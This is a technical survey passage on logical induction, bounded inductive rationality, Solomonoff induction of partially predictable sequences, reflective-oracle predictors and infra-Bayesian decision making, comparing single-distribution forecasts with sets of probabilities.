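*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* (2005) extends the theorem to outcomes that are vectors, so a forecaster can set many prices at once. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar method for a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics. On day n, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. A theorem prover slowly lists what it has proved. For example, by day n it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

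The skeptics here are traders, programs that issue buy and sell orders each day. A trader's computing time on day n can grow only polynomially with n, and its orders must depend continuously on the prices. Some sentences are never proved or disproved, so their shares never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of truth values that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with what the prover has listed so far. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and plausible worlds, the value of its holdings has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader exploits the market, and a market that satisfies it is called a logical inductor.

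Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked $4.50 before then, and by day 1,000 it is $500 ahead in every plausible world. A trader can also profit from sentences that the prover never settles. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true but never shows which, and their prices are $0.20 and $0.30. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

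To construct a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues combine all the traders into one. They list every polynomial-time trader and make copies of each with different budgets, scaling down a copy's orders so that it can never lose more than its budget of b dollars. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a large enough budget leaves its orders unchanged. They then add up the orders, giving the kth trader's copy with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b) and including one more trader each day. With these weights, the copies can lose at most $2 in total, and the combined trader exploits the market if any single trader does.

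The market then only has to set prices against this one trader. Consider a rule that adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The rule is continuous because the orders are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there is a list of prices that it leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. For one sentence and a trader who buys 0.6 − p shares at price p, the rule turns every price into 0.6, which is also the defensive forecast.

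The algorithm searches for an approximate solution, at which the combined trader gains no more than 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The combined trader's total gains are therefore less than $1, so neither it nor any polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

### What a logical inductor learns

The guarantees all follow from the criterion, because if one failed, some trader could make unlimited profits. For example, if a price kept moving from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high. Every price therefore converges. In the limit the prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences that the axioms refute, and a value in between for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

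Some of this learning happens long before the relevant proofs are found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far longer on each larger input, and nobody can prove the general pattern. A logical inductor will learn to give the sentence "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" a probability close to 1 by day n, even if the program would not finish running on that input until long afterwards. If no trader can predict certain distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability close to 0.1.

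Nature's rule from the calibration argument can also be written as a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences converge to 0.5, and they get so close that no trader can profit by predicting which side of 0.5 they will fall on.

The inductor's prices are calibrated if the frequency of truth converges. If it keeps giving prices near 0.8, for example, about 80 percent of those sentences turn out true in the long run. But the frequency may not converge. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a separate unpredictable digit of π decides whether the sentences in each group are all true or all false. A price of 0.5 is sensible for each sentence, but each group, once complete, makes up about 90 percent of the sentences so far, so the frequency of truth keeps swinging between high and low values. The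 inductor is guaranteed to be unbiased on such a sequence only if it can learn how earlier sentences turned out before it has to price the next one.

### What this does to the case for sets

Logical induction undermines the common argument that a limited reasoner should report bounds because it cannot compute exact probabilities. A logical inductor is computable, yet it learns to assign probability 0.1 to "this digit of π is a 7" before anyone computes the digit, while the provable bounds are still 0 and 1.

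The reasoner doesn't need a true model of its subject either. Each hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture has to predict everything, but a trader may use only the rule that a sentence and its double negation should have the same price. It can profit when the two prices differ, and its trades bring them together, without predicting whether the sentence is true. Traders are like incomplete models in this way, and researchers have since used the same method to build forecasters for incomplete models. The method is not limited to mathematics, since Garrabrant and colleagues note that the sentences could also describe the bits in a webcam image.

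These theorems do not refute other arguments for sets. Someone who thinks exact numbers misrepresent thin evidence can accept all the theorems, because the criterion does not single out one correct price. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so the criterion allows any prices for the first million days. A defender of sets could say that it leaves the reasoner's beliefs on any particular day completely open.

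The criterion also does not protect the reasoner against an opponent with more computing power than the traders. If the opponent has already computed the digit of π, the reasoner may still want to use an interval to decide which bets to decline.

### No useful deadline and no usable algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can take any theorem and any required price below 1, such as 0.99, and return a time after which a logical inductor always prices the theorem above that level. Suppose such a function existed. For any sentence, we could search for a proof while also checking, for higher and higher required prices, whether the sentence's price is ever too low after the time the function returns. If the sentence is a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to something below 1, so we would eventually find a price that is too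 low. We could therefore decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible for a theory that can describe computer programs.

The known algorithm is also too slow to be practical. It finds prices by brute force, and even 20 sentences priced in whole cents have about 10^40 possible price lists. For each list, it may have to check the combined trader's profit under a million assignments of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues say they do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They hope faster methods will imitate these inductors, as practical methods for combining predictors imitate uncomputable ideals. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) adds that the theory gives no upper bounds on a bounded reasoner's abilities and no effective estimates of the computation it needs.

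These limits make single-valued forecasts compare less well with sets. Bounded conditioning gives an interval that is correct whenever the reasoner stops, provided its model is right, while a logical inductor's price on a given day has no such guarantee. Defensive forecasting does better, since its limit of 0.043 applies after a known number of forecasts and the simplified algorithm is fast. But the limit holds only for the tests its designer has chosen.

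### From good prices to good actions

Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that an agent can do badly by choosing the action with the highest expected reward at a logical inductor's prices. Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.5 or open a box that contains 0.9. If the prices imply that opening the box would probably earn nothing, the agent never opens it. Any bet on what the agent would get by opening the box is then called off, so no trader can profit by correcting the price. The agent could occasionally open the box at random, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do not think that a theory of rationality should require agents to randomize.

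"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" evaluates an agent only by the rewards it actually receives. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and then gets a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and the total by which the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises must grow without limit.

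Suppose the options are a sure 0.4 and a ticket that pays a distant binary digit of π, with a new digit each round. One hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the ticket pays 0.5 on average, so the tests will never discredit this hypothesis. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 0.49. Because the agent must not overestimate, it must also earn that much, so it has to choose the ticket almost every time.

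Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but cannot bid more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Wealth cannot fall below zero, so the agent's total overestimate never exceeds the total allowances. After 10,000 rounds the allowances total about 16, or 0.0016 per round. But with this schedule, the allowances for hypothesis 100 would take more than 10^2,000 rounds to add up to 0.5. A BRIA also needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

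The theory can handle environments that predict the agent. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that takes the second option always gets 0, so a BRIA learns to take the sure 0.5. This choice fails the standard of regret minimization, because the second option would have given 1 each time.

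Oesterheld and colleagues reply that minimizing regret can lower the reward an agent gets. Suppose the environment can predict the agent's probabilities but not the result of its draw, so the second option pays 1 with the same probability that the agent chooses the first. An agent that minimizes regret chooses each option half the time and earns 0.5 on average, but it would earn 0.5625 if it chose the second option only a quarter of the time.

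A BRIA uses single-valued estimates, but it also gets a form of worst-case protection. If it can efficiently identify an option whose reward is always at least L, its average reward will be at least L in the long run. A hypothesis that promises L does not specify how the reward varies above L, so its promise works much like a lower expectation.

The guarantee can be modest in games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a BRIA is guaranteed only 0.2, the reward when both players defect. Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost all the time, which regret-minimizing players cannot, but the criterion also allows many worse outcomes. The criterion is designed for an agent that cares only about the reward in the current round, and long-term planning would require a different one.

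### One forecast for many decision makers

A least favorable prior has to change with the loss function, but calibrated forecasts can serve people with very different losses, even if the forecaster doesn't know what those losses are. Suppose it rains on 70 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.7. One person cancels a picnic if the probability of rain is above 0.5, and another cancels a wedding only if it is above 0.8. On those days the first person cancels and the second doesn't, and neither would do better overall by always making the opposite choice.

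Robert Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2023 that these users need less than calibration. Their randomized forecaster keeps every user's regret against the best fixed action to the order of √T over T rounds, for all bounded payoffs at once. No forecaster can guarantee a calibration error that small. In 2025, Princewill Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Michael Kim extended the comparison from fixed actions to a class of prediction rules. For every loss function that does not change too abruptly, their forecaster's regret against the best rule in the class is almost as low as if it had been given that function in advance.

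These results partly answer the objection that a single distribution is useful only for the loss its designer had in mind. The averages matter only to a user who acts on many forecasts, so they offer little to someone planning a single event, such as a wedding. Like other regret bounds, these are also weak against opponents who react to the player's actions. If a player always defects against tit-for-tat, a forecast that the opponent will almost certainly defect is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the player no reason to start cooperating.

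## Learning a rule that covers only part of the data, 2009 to 2026

Unlike the traders in a logical inductor, the hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture cannot specialize in one regularity, so it is not obvious that a mixture can learn a rule that covers only part of the data. Researchers have studied this question using endless sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11 00, in which every even bit copies the bit before it. The odd bits are arbitrary, and there may be no program that generates them.

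In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) remarked that any child would soon predict the even bits, and asked whether Solomonoff induction, the best-known ideal Bayesian predictor, would too. The question matters for any learner that has to label things it cannot predict. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives the example of recognizing characters in images. A fairly simple rule probably maps an image to the right character, but there may be no simple, or even computable, model of which images come next.

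### How a mixture can miss a perfect rule

Suppose nine in ten of the odd bits are 1, and a learner has two hypotheses with equal prior weight. The first treats the odd bits as fair coin flips and each even bit as an exact copy of the odd bit before it, so it incurs one bit of log loss per pair. The second leaves out the copying rule and gives every bit a probability of 0.9 of being 1. Its average loss is 0.47 bits per prediction, or 0.94 per pair. After 1,000 pairs, the odds favor the second hypothesis by about 2^62 to 1. Whenever an odd bit is 0, the mixture then gives the correct even bit a probability of only about 0.1, even though the rule has never failed, because the only hypothesis that includes the rule had too much loss on the odd bits.

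A larger class would also contain a hypothesis that applies the copying rule to the even bits and gets the frequency of the odd bits right. In general, adding the rule to a hypothesis makes its program only slightly longer and improves its predictions of the even bits. But if the odd bits follow no computable pattern, the mixture could keep shifting its weight to new hypotheses that lack the rule but happen to fit the odd bits so far. Something similar happened with the classifiers that were lucky so far. The log-loss bound doesn't exclude this, because it limits only the mixture's total loss, and lucky predictions of the odd bits can offset errors on the even ones.

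### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed his predictor in 1964. Imagine a universal computer that runs a program made of fair coin flips. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x. This amounts to a Bayesian mixture,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν))·ν(x),

where the sum covers all hypotheses ν that a computer can represent in a certain sense, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. AIXI extends the same mixture to agents that act.

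If a computable distribution with a k-bit program generates the data, the expected sum of the forecasts' squared errors over the infinite future is at most 0.35k plus a constant. But this guarantee requires the entire source to be computable, including the odd-numbered bits.

A mixture over all computable distributions, the obvious class of hypotheses, cannot itself be computable. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why, with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. As with the rule that defeats calibration, a computable forecaster can never learn the computable sequence that always goes against its forecasts.

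Solomonoff and Leonid Levin therefore used a larger class, which contains everything that a program can approximate from below. Some of the programs behind these hypotheses stop producing output, so their probabilities for a next 0 and a next 1 can add up to less than 1. The larger class does contain its own mixture, but the mixture's forecasts are only limit computable. A program can produce guesses that converge to the right forecast, but it gives no sign of how close they are. Sterkenburg objects that anyone using the forecasts has to stop at some guess. If a computable procedure decides when to stop, Putnam's argument applies to the result.

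### Lost probability and its repair

Lattimore and colleagues found that the missing probability matters for the copying problem. They chose a number n and used M's own values to build a string, starting from the empty string. A program approximates M from below, and whenever it finds that adding a bit would give a string with probability above 2^(−n), it adds the opposite bit instead. Each step discards at least 2^(−n) of probability, so the process must end. At that point, the two possible continuations together have probability at most 2^(1−n). But the string is much more probable, because a program needs only the number n to produce it. If n is 100, the predictor assigns a probability of only about 2^(−86), ignoring constant factors, to there being any next bit.

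They then joined such strings together and wrote every bit twice, so the resulting sequence obeys the copying rule. But the probability M gives to the correct even bits does not converge to 1. This is because M keeps giving a substantial probability to the sequence ending, not because it favors the wrong bit.

Solomonoff had already suggested normalizing the predictor by dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum. Lattimore and colleagues proved that if a computable rule predicts some of the bits in a sequence and is never wrong, the probability that the normalized predictor gives to the correct value converges to 1 on those bits. This holds however complex the other bits are. The result surprised them because earlier theorems about Solomonoff induction did not depend on normalization.

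Their proof stops each program whose output breaks the rule at its first mistake, which turns it into a program that prints one finite string. Such programs have a negligible share of the total weight in the long run. The last step relied on an unpublished result by other mathematicians, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public proof of it. They instead proved convergence using a game in which two players gradually assign probability to strings. They also think that whether the unnormalized predictor fails depends on the version of M.

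Their proof gives the first rates of convergence. If the rule's program is k bits long, the sum of squared errors on the bits the rule covers is at most of order k⁴·4^k. For a 20-bit program this is about 10^17, ignoring constants. They do not know whether a bound polynomial in k is possible. The sum of the unsquared errors can exceed any fixed limit on long enough sequences, even if the rule is just that every even bit is 0.

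For classification rules that run within a fixed time limit, the bound is far better, of order k³ log⁴k, or about 3 million for 20 bits. The proof groups the candidate classifiers by majority vote, as the halving algorithm does. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white movies from color ones, which should be easy to learn even though any realistic distribution over movies would be very complex.

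All of these rules are deterministic. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the normalized predictor also learns stochastic rules, such as each even bit copying the bit before it with probability 0.9.

### Sets as hypotheses, a single distribution as the forecast

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, treated the rule as a hypothesis. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. For the copying rule, the set contains every distribution under which each even bit equals the bit before it with probability 1, with no restriction on the odd bits. Mixing two such distributions gives another one, so the set is convex.

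Incomplete models can also describe stochastic features. Suppose a sensor has three possible readings, and 30 percent of the time it gives a random one instead of the correct one. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring. The set of all distributions with this property is an incomplete model that fits any process seen through the sensor.

Under Kosoy's theorem, a single forecaster works for every incomplete model on a countable list, provided the models satisfy some technical conditions. If the true distribution belongs to a model on the list, then with probability 1 the distance between the forecast and the set of distributions that the model still allows, given the history so far, goes to zero. If the true distribution belongs to several models, the forecasts approach all of them. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the true distribution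 from within the set and makes it depend on the forecasts.

The forecaster sets prices in a market like a logical inductor's, and each incomplete model has its own gamblers. Suppose a model requires the probability that the next bit is 1 to lie between 0.6 and 0.8. If the forecast is 0.5, a gambler can pay 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if the bit is 1, and expect to gain at least 0.1 under every distribution in the set. If the forecast is 0.7, no bet has a positive expected gain under every distribution, so the gambler doesn't bet. For more complicated models, the bet comes from the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees a plane that separates a convex set from a forecast at some distance from it.

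The gamblers take only bets whose expected gain is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk, and they wait until earlier bets are nearly settled before placing new ones. If the truth is in the set and the forecasts keep straying from the set, a gambler will make unlimited profits with probability 1. The market's prices prevent that, so the forecasts have to approach the set.

This convergence is weaker than in the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which covers every future event. Under the copying rule, the forecast probability of a match converges to 1 for the pair any fixed number of places ahead. Kosoy's theorem does not guarantee that the probability that all future pairs match also converges to 1. It gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy did not analyze how much computation the forecaster needs.

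The hypotheses here are sets, but the forecast is always a single distribution. It assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits, although the theorem guarantees nothing about those probabilities. The result therefore supports using sets as hypotheses but gives no reason to use them as beliefs.

### A predictor whose class contains its own forecasts

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) returned to a mixture of complete hypotheses and gave it access to a reflective oracle, which restores the grain of truth in games. A program can query the oracle on whether a given machine, after a given history, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle may answer at random only if the probability is exactly p.

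Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is consistent with a random answer. If a machine may fail to halt, the oracle also divides the probability that it doesn't halt between the outputs 0 and 1.

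The oracle's main advantage is that the hypothesis class contains the predictor itself and everything a program can compute from its forecasts. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis that uses the predictor's forecasts may fall outside the class, because the forecasts are harder to compute than the hypotheses in the class.

Kusum uses this to avoid the problem with the odd bits. A rule gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the probability that the next bit is 1, and both may depend on the history. The comparison hypothesis clips the predictor's own forecast to this interval, much as Huber clipped large errors.

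| Situation | Allowed probability of 1 | Predictor's forecast | Comparison hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rule, before an odd bit | 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Copying rule, after an odd 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Copying rule, after an odd 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Stochastic rule | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The comparison hypothesis makes the same forecast as the predictor on the odd bits, so any difference in their losses comes from the bits that the rule covers. Because the comparison hypothesis is in the class, the usual log-loss bound for mixtures applies. On every sequence, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of the comparison hypothesis by at most (K(l,u) + C)·ln 2 nats, where K(l,u) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the two bounds and C is a constant that does not depend on the rule.

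The next step shows that the predictor loses something every time its forecast leaves the interval. Suppose the interval is 0.6 to 0.8, the true probability is 0.7 and the predictor says 0.5. The predictor then expects to lose 0.061 nats more than the comparison hypothesis under the true distribution. If the true probability is 0.6, the least helpful value in the interval, the difference is 0.020. In general, it is at least twice the squared distance d between the forecast and the interval. Adding this up over all rounds gives

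2·E[Σ d²] ≤ (K(l,u) + C)·ln 2

for every true distribution that obeys the rule. The distance therefore goes to zero with probability 1.

If K + C is 100 bits, the right side is 69.3, so the expected sum of the squared distances is at most 34.7. Every violation larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum. On average, the predictor therefore makes at most about 3,500 such violations over the infinite future, and at most about 139 violations larger than 0.5. The bound does not limit how late they occur.

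The same inequality gives a stronger result for the copying rule. The comparison hypothesis has zero loss on the even bits, so the predictor's total loss on them is at most 69.3 nats on every sequence that obeys the rule. It can therefore give the correct even bit a probability below 0.9 at most about 660 times. Its plain errors also total at most 69.3, whereas the total for the ordinary normalized predictor can grow without bound.

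The same theorem covers stochastic rules, since the two bounds can be equal. If each even bit copies the bit before it with probability 0.9, the forecasts for the even bits converge to 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the preceding bit. This answers the open question from 2011 for the reflective predictor, but Kusum notes that the question remains open for the ordinary predictor.

Kusum's theorem covers fewer kinds of incomplete model than Kosoy's. It bounds the next bit separately after each history, like the rectangular sets in robust MDPs, so it cannot cover a model that says only that an unknown probability stays the same from round to round. An extension covers events within the next m bits, such as at least three of the next ten being 1, but its bound is more than m times as large. With m = 10 and the same 100 bits, the predictor could make about 36,000 violations larger than 0.1. The theorem's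 advantages are that it gives an explicit bound and that one predictor handles every computable rule of this kind without the designer having to list any.

### What single distributions gain from this

Kusum's result offers considerable support for sharp credences. Every hypothesis in the class is a complete distribution, and so is the forecast. Sets appear only in the theorem, where they describe what the predictor will learn. A learner therefore does not always need sets among its hypotheses to learn a rule that leaves most of the world unspecified.

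The drawback of this predictor is that it needs a reflective oracle. In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein showed that such an oracle can be limit computable, like Solomonoff's forecasts. Sterkenburg's objection applies again, because nobody can tell when an approximation is good enough to use. Learners with limited computation need partial rules most, but they cannot run this predictor.

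However, such a learner can use the same idea with a finite list of rules. Kosoy points out that if only the next observation matters, the copying rule is what online learning theorists call a sleeping expert, one that sometimes abstains. The learner can treat an abstaining expert as agreeing with the mixture's forecast. In the earlier example, the list could contain the copying rule and the hypothesis that gives every bit a probability of 0.9 of being 1. On the odd bits, the copying rule adopts the mixture's forecast of 0.9, so its odds against the other hypothesis don't change. On the even bits, it gains an average of 0.47 bits over that hypothesis. After 20 pairs, 18 of them 11 and two 00, the odds favor the copying rule by about 670 to 1.

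Interval rules work the same way. For any candidate forecast p, the learner can clip p into each rule's interval and take the weighted average of the results. It looks for a p that equals this average, which it can find by repeatedly halving the range. With 1,024 equally weighted rules, one of them a fair coin to keep the forecasts away from 0 and 1, Kusum's argument implies that the forecasts violate any true rule by more than 0.1 at most about 350 times on average. The learner needs the oracle only to cover all computable rules at once. But it still has to evaluate every rule on its list, so a list of 2^100 rules is as impractical as it was for exponential weights.

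All these guarantees concern forecasts, and a good forecast may be a poor guide to action. Suppose an opponent chooses the odd bits, and the learner's forecast for the next one is 0.7. The opponent offers a ticket for 0.6 that pays 1 if the bit is 1. A learner that trusts its forecast expects to gain 0.1, so it buys the ticket. The opponent then makes the bit 0. The copying rule allows any probability for odd bits, so none of the theorems about it prevents this. A learner that applied the maximin rule to the incomplete model would find a worst-case expected gain of −0.6 and decline. It would still bet on the even bits, where the copying rule guarantees the outcome. The set of models retains the information about whether a probability comes from a learned rule or is only a guess, which the forecast of 0.7 does not show.

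Kusum also proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, under tests that weight forecasts smoothly. But these tests group rounds only by forecast, so the opponent can offer tickets only before choosing 0 and keep the forecasts calibrated by choosing 1 often enough in the other rounds. A defender of single distributions has a good reply if the learner's data include the offers, because the predictor will then learn another partial rule, "after an offer, the bit is 0". It is harder to defend single distributions against an opponent who varies the pattern.

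The learner in these theorems also watches the sequence without acting. Hutter connected the copying problem to the harder question of how well AIXI copes with complex but irrelevant observations when it must act. An agent that acts, like the one that never opened the box, may never test its forecasts about the actions it avoids. Infra-Bayesians therefore keep the sets when choosing actions, and replace each environment with a law that allows a set of distributions after each history and action.

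## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses as sets of distributions, 2020 to 2025

In 2020, Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, presented infra-Bayesianism in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They now advise newcomers to instead read Gelb's 2025 series, which restates the theory more simply.

### Laws and Murphy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a hypothesis is an environment, which gives a single distribution over the next observation after each history and action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a law, which allows a set of distributions. For example, a law can require every even bit in a sequence to copy the bit before it, and allow any distribution for the odd bits.

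Appel and Kosoy use the name Murphy for whatever selects the worst distribution that the law allows. David Matolcsi's *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* (2023) describes Murphy as a malevolent deity who knows the agent's whole policy from the start and wants its lifetime loss to be as large as possible, but has to obey the law. Murphy is only a way of talking about a maximum in a formula. If Λ(π) is the set of distributions over complete histories that law Λ allows when the agent follows policy π, the worst-case loss is

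max over P in Λ(π) of E_P[loss].

Suppose an agent guesses every bit of a sequence, cannot randomize, and loses 1 for each mistake. If it always guesses 1, Murphy can make every bit 0 without breaking the copying rule, so the worst-case loss is 1 per bit. If the agent instead repeats the previous bit at every even position, Murphy can make it wrong only at the odd positions, so the worst-case loss is 1/2 per bit, the lowest any policy can achieve. A policy's regret against a law is its worst-case loss minus the lowest worst-case loss that any policy achieves under that law, so always guessing 1 has a regret of 1/2 per bit.

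One way to build a law is to start with a set of environments, but different sets can give the same law. Suppose the outcome is always 0 in one environment and always 1 in another. Adding a third environment, in which the outcome equals the agent's action, does not change the law, because the third environment behaves like the first if the agent takes action 0 and like the second if it takes action 1. Appel and Kosoy therefore define a hypothesis by the distributions that each policy could lead to, not by a list of environments.

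The agent plans for the worst distribution in its set, whereas UCRL2 plans for the best one in its confidence set. Kosoy's reason is that only planning for the worst case gives a guarantee. If the true environment obeys the law, the agent does at least as well as it calculated.

### The prior over laws

It is easy to get the impression that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about everything. In fact it has an ordinary prior over many laws and assumes the worst only within each one. If law i has prior weight ζ(i), the value of a policy π is

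Σ ζ(i) · (lowest expected reward of π under law i).

A reader of the 2020 posts gave the example of someone playing a bandit game while a meteor might be about to come through the ceiling. Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.6 and arm B gives 0.5, but both are worth nothing if the meteor strikes. The player can also stop and say goodbye to loved ones, which is worth 0.1 whether or not the meteor strikes. The last two columns of the table compare two ways of modelling this. One puts both possibilities into a single credal set, and the other gives a prior weight of 95 percent to the ordinary game and 5 percent to a law that allows the meteor.

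| Option | Ordinary game | Law that allows the meteor | Worst case over one set | Value with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.570 |
| Arm B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Say goodbye | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

The player says goodbye when using one set, but pulls arm A when using the prior. Appel explained that a law under which every action does equally badly does not affect the decision, because it changes the value of every option by the same amount. In this example, the meteor would matter only if its law had a prior weight above 5/6.

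The agent can also treat the prior and the laws as a single credal set. As Kosoy told Filan (2021) in an interview, each member of that set is an average of one distribution from each law, weighted by the prior. If the meteor law allows anything, the set is Huber's contamination neighborhood of the ordinary game, with ε = 0.05. Applying the maximin rule to this set gives the values in the last column. How pessimistic the agent is therefore depends on how much prior weight it puts on vague laws.

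Vague laws still influence the agent when its actions change the worst case. Suppose an agent has a tank of fuel and, under one law, a saboteur may use whatever fuel is left to do damage. Burning the fuel now lowers the agent's utility by 0.3 if there is no saboteur and raises its worst-case utility by 0.5 if there may be one. The agent burns the fuel if the saboteur law has a prior weight above 0.375, so it keeps the fuel at a weight of 0.05.

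It may look inconsistent to give the agent a prior over laws when it cannot assign probabilities to everything inside a law. Kosoy suggests imagining an ideal prior over detailed hypotheses that are too complex to compute with, and replacing each hypothesis with a simpler law that it satisfies. The weights then carry over to the laws. They can also express how much regret the designer will tolerate under each law, since complex laws take longer to learn. On this second reading, the prior is a tool for designing the agent and need not describe anyone's beliefs.

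As observations come in, the agent relies more on the laws that keep predicting well. Matolcsi points out that it also has to stay alert, because Murphy plans for the long run and may follow a pattern for a while just to mislead the agent. Some classes of laws are learnable, meaning that one policy can have low regret against every law in the class if the agent is patient enough. However, Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* judges the resulting guarantees fairly weak so far.

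### Updating without abandoning the plan

A Bayesian updates by conditioning a single distribution on what happened, and the obvious way to update a credal set is to condition every member separately. Kosoy explained in the interview that an agent that does this may no longer want to follow the plan it judged best beforehand. A maximin plan often accepts a worse result in one situation to protect the agent in another, and conditioning on the first situation discards the second.

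Appel and Kosoy illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments it is in and assigns them no probabilities. In the first, called COPY, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, called REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and, in the version used here, 0.1 for saying "heads". In the original example this last payoff is 0, which makes the agent indifferent after conditioning rather than leading it to contradict its plan outright.

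Before the flip, always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5. Naming the side that came up has an expected reward of 1 in COPY but 0.3 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.3. The other two plans guarantee at most 0.3. The agent therefore plans to say "tails" every time.

Now the coin lands heads. If the agent conditions each environment on this and applies the maximin rule again, "heads" guarantees 0.1 and "tails" guarantees nothing, so the agent says "heads" and breaks its plan.

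Appel and Kosoy prevent this by storing two more numbers with each distribution. The scale is the probability that the distribution gave to what the agent has observed. The offset is the expected reward from the outcomes that did not occur, given what the agent planned to do in them. A scaled distribution with its offset is called an affine measure. After heads, both environments have a scale of 0.5. The agent would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails, so the offset is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS.

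| Update after heads | Agent says | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition each environment | "Heads" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Condition each environment | "Tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep scale and offset | "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Keep scale and offset | "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

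With the scale and offset, the agent says "tails". The last two rows contain the values it calculated before the flip, so it cannot come to disagree with its plan. A last step rescales all the values without changing their order.

The scale matters most when the distributions disagree about how likely the observation was. Suppose the observation had probability 0.5 under P and only 0.01 under Q. The agent is offered a bet with an expected gain of 1 under P and an expected loss of 1 under Q. Had it observed something else, it would have received 0.4, so the offsets are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for P and 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 for Q. Taking the bet is worth 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 under P and −0.01 + 0.396 = 0.386 under Q. Declining is worth only the offsets, 0.2 and 0.396. The agent takes the bet because its minimum, 0.386, is higher than the minimum for declining, 0.2. If the agent had conditioned P and Q separately,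 it would have declined, because it would have given Q as much influence as P even though the observation was very unlikely under Q.

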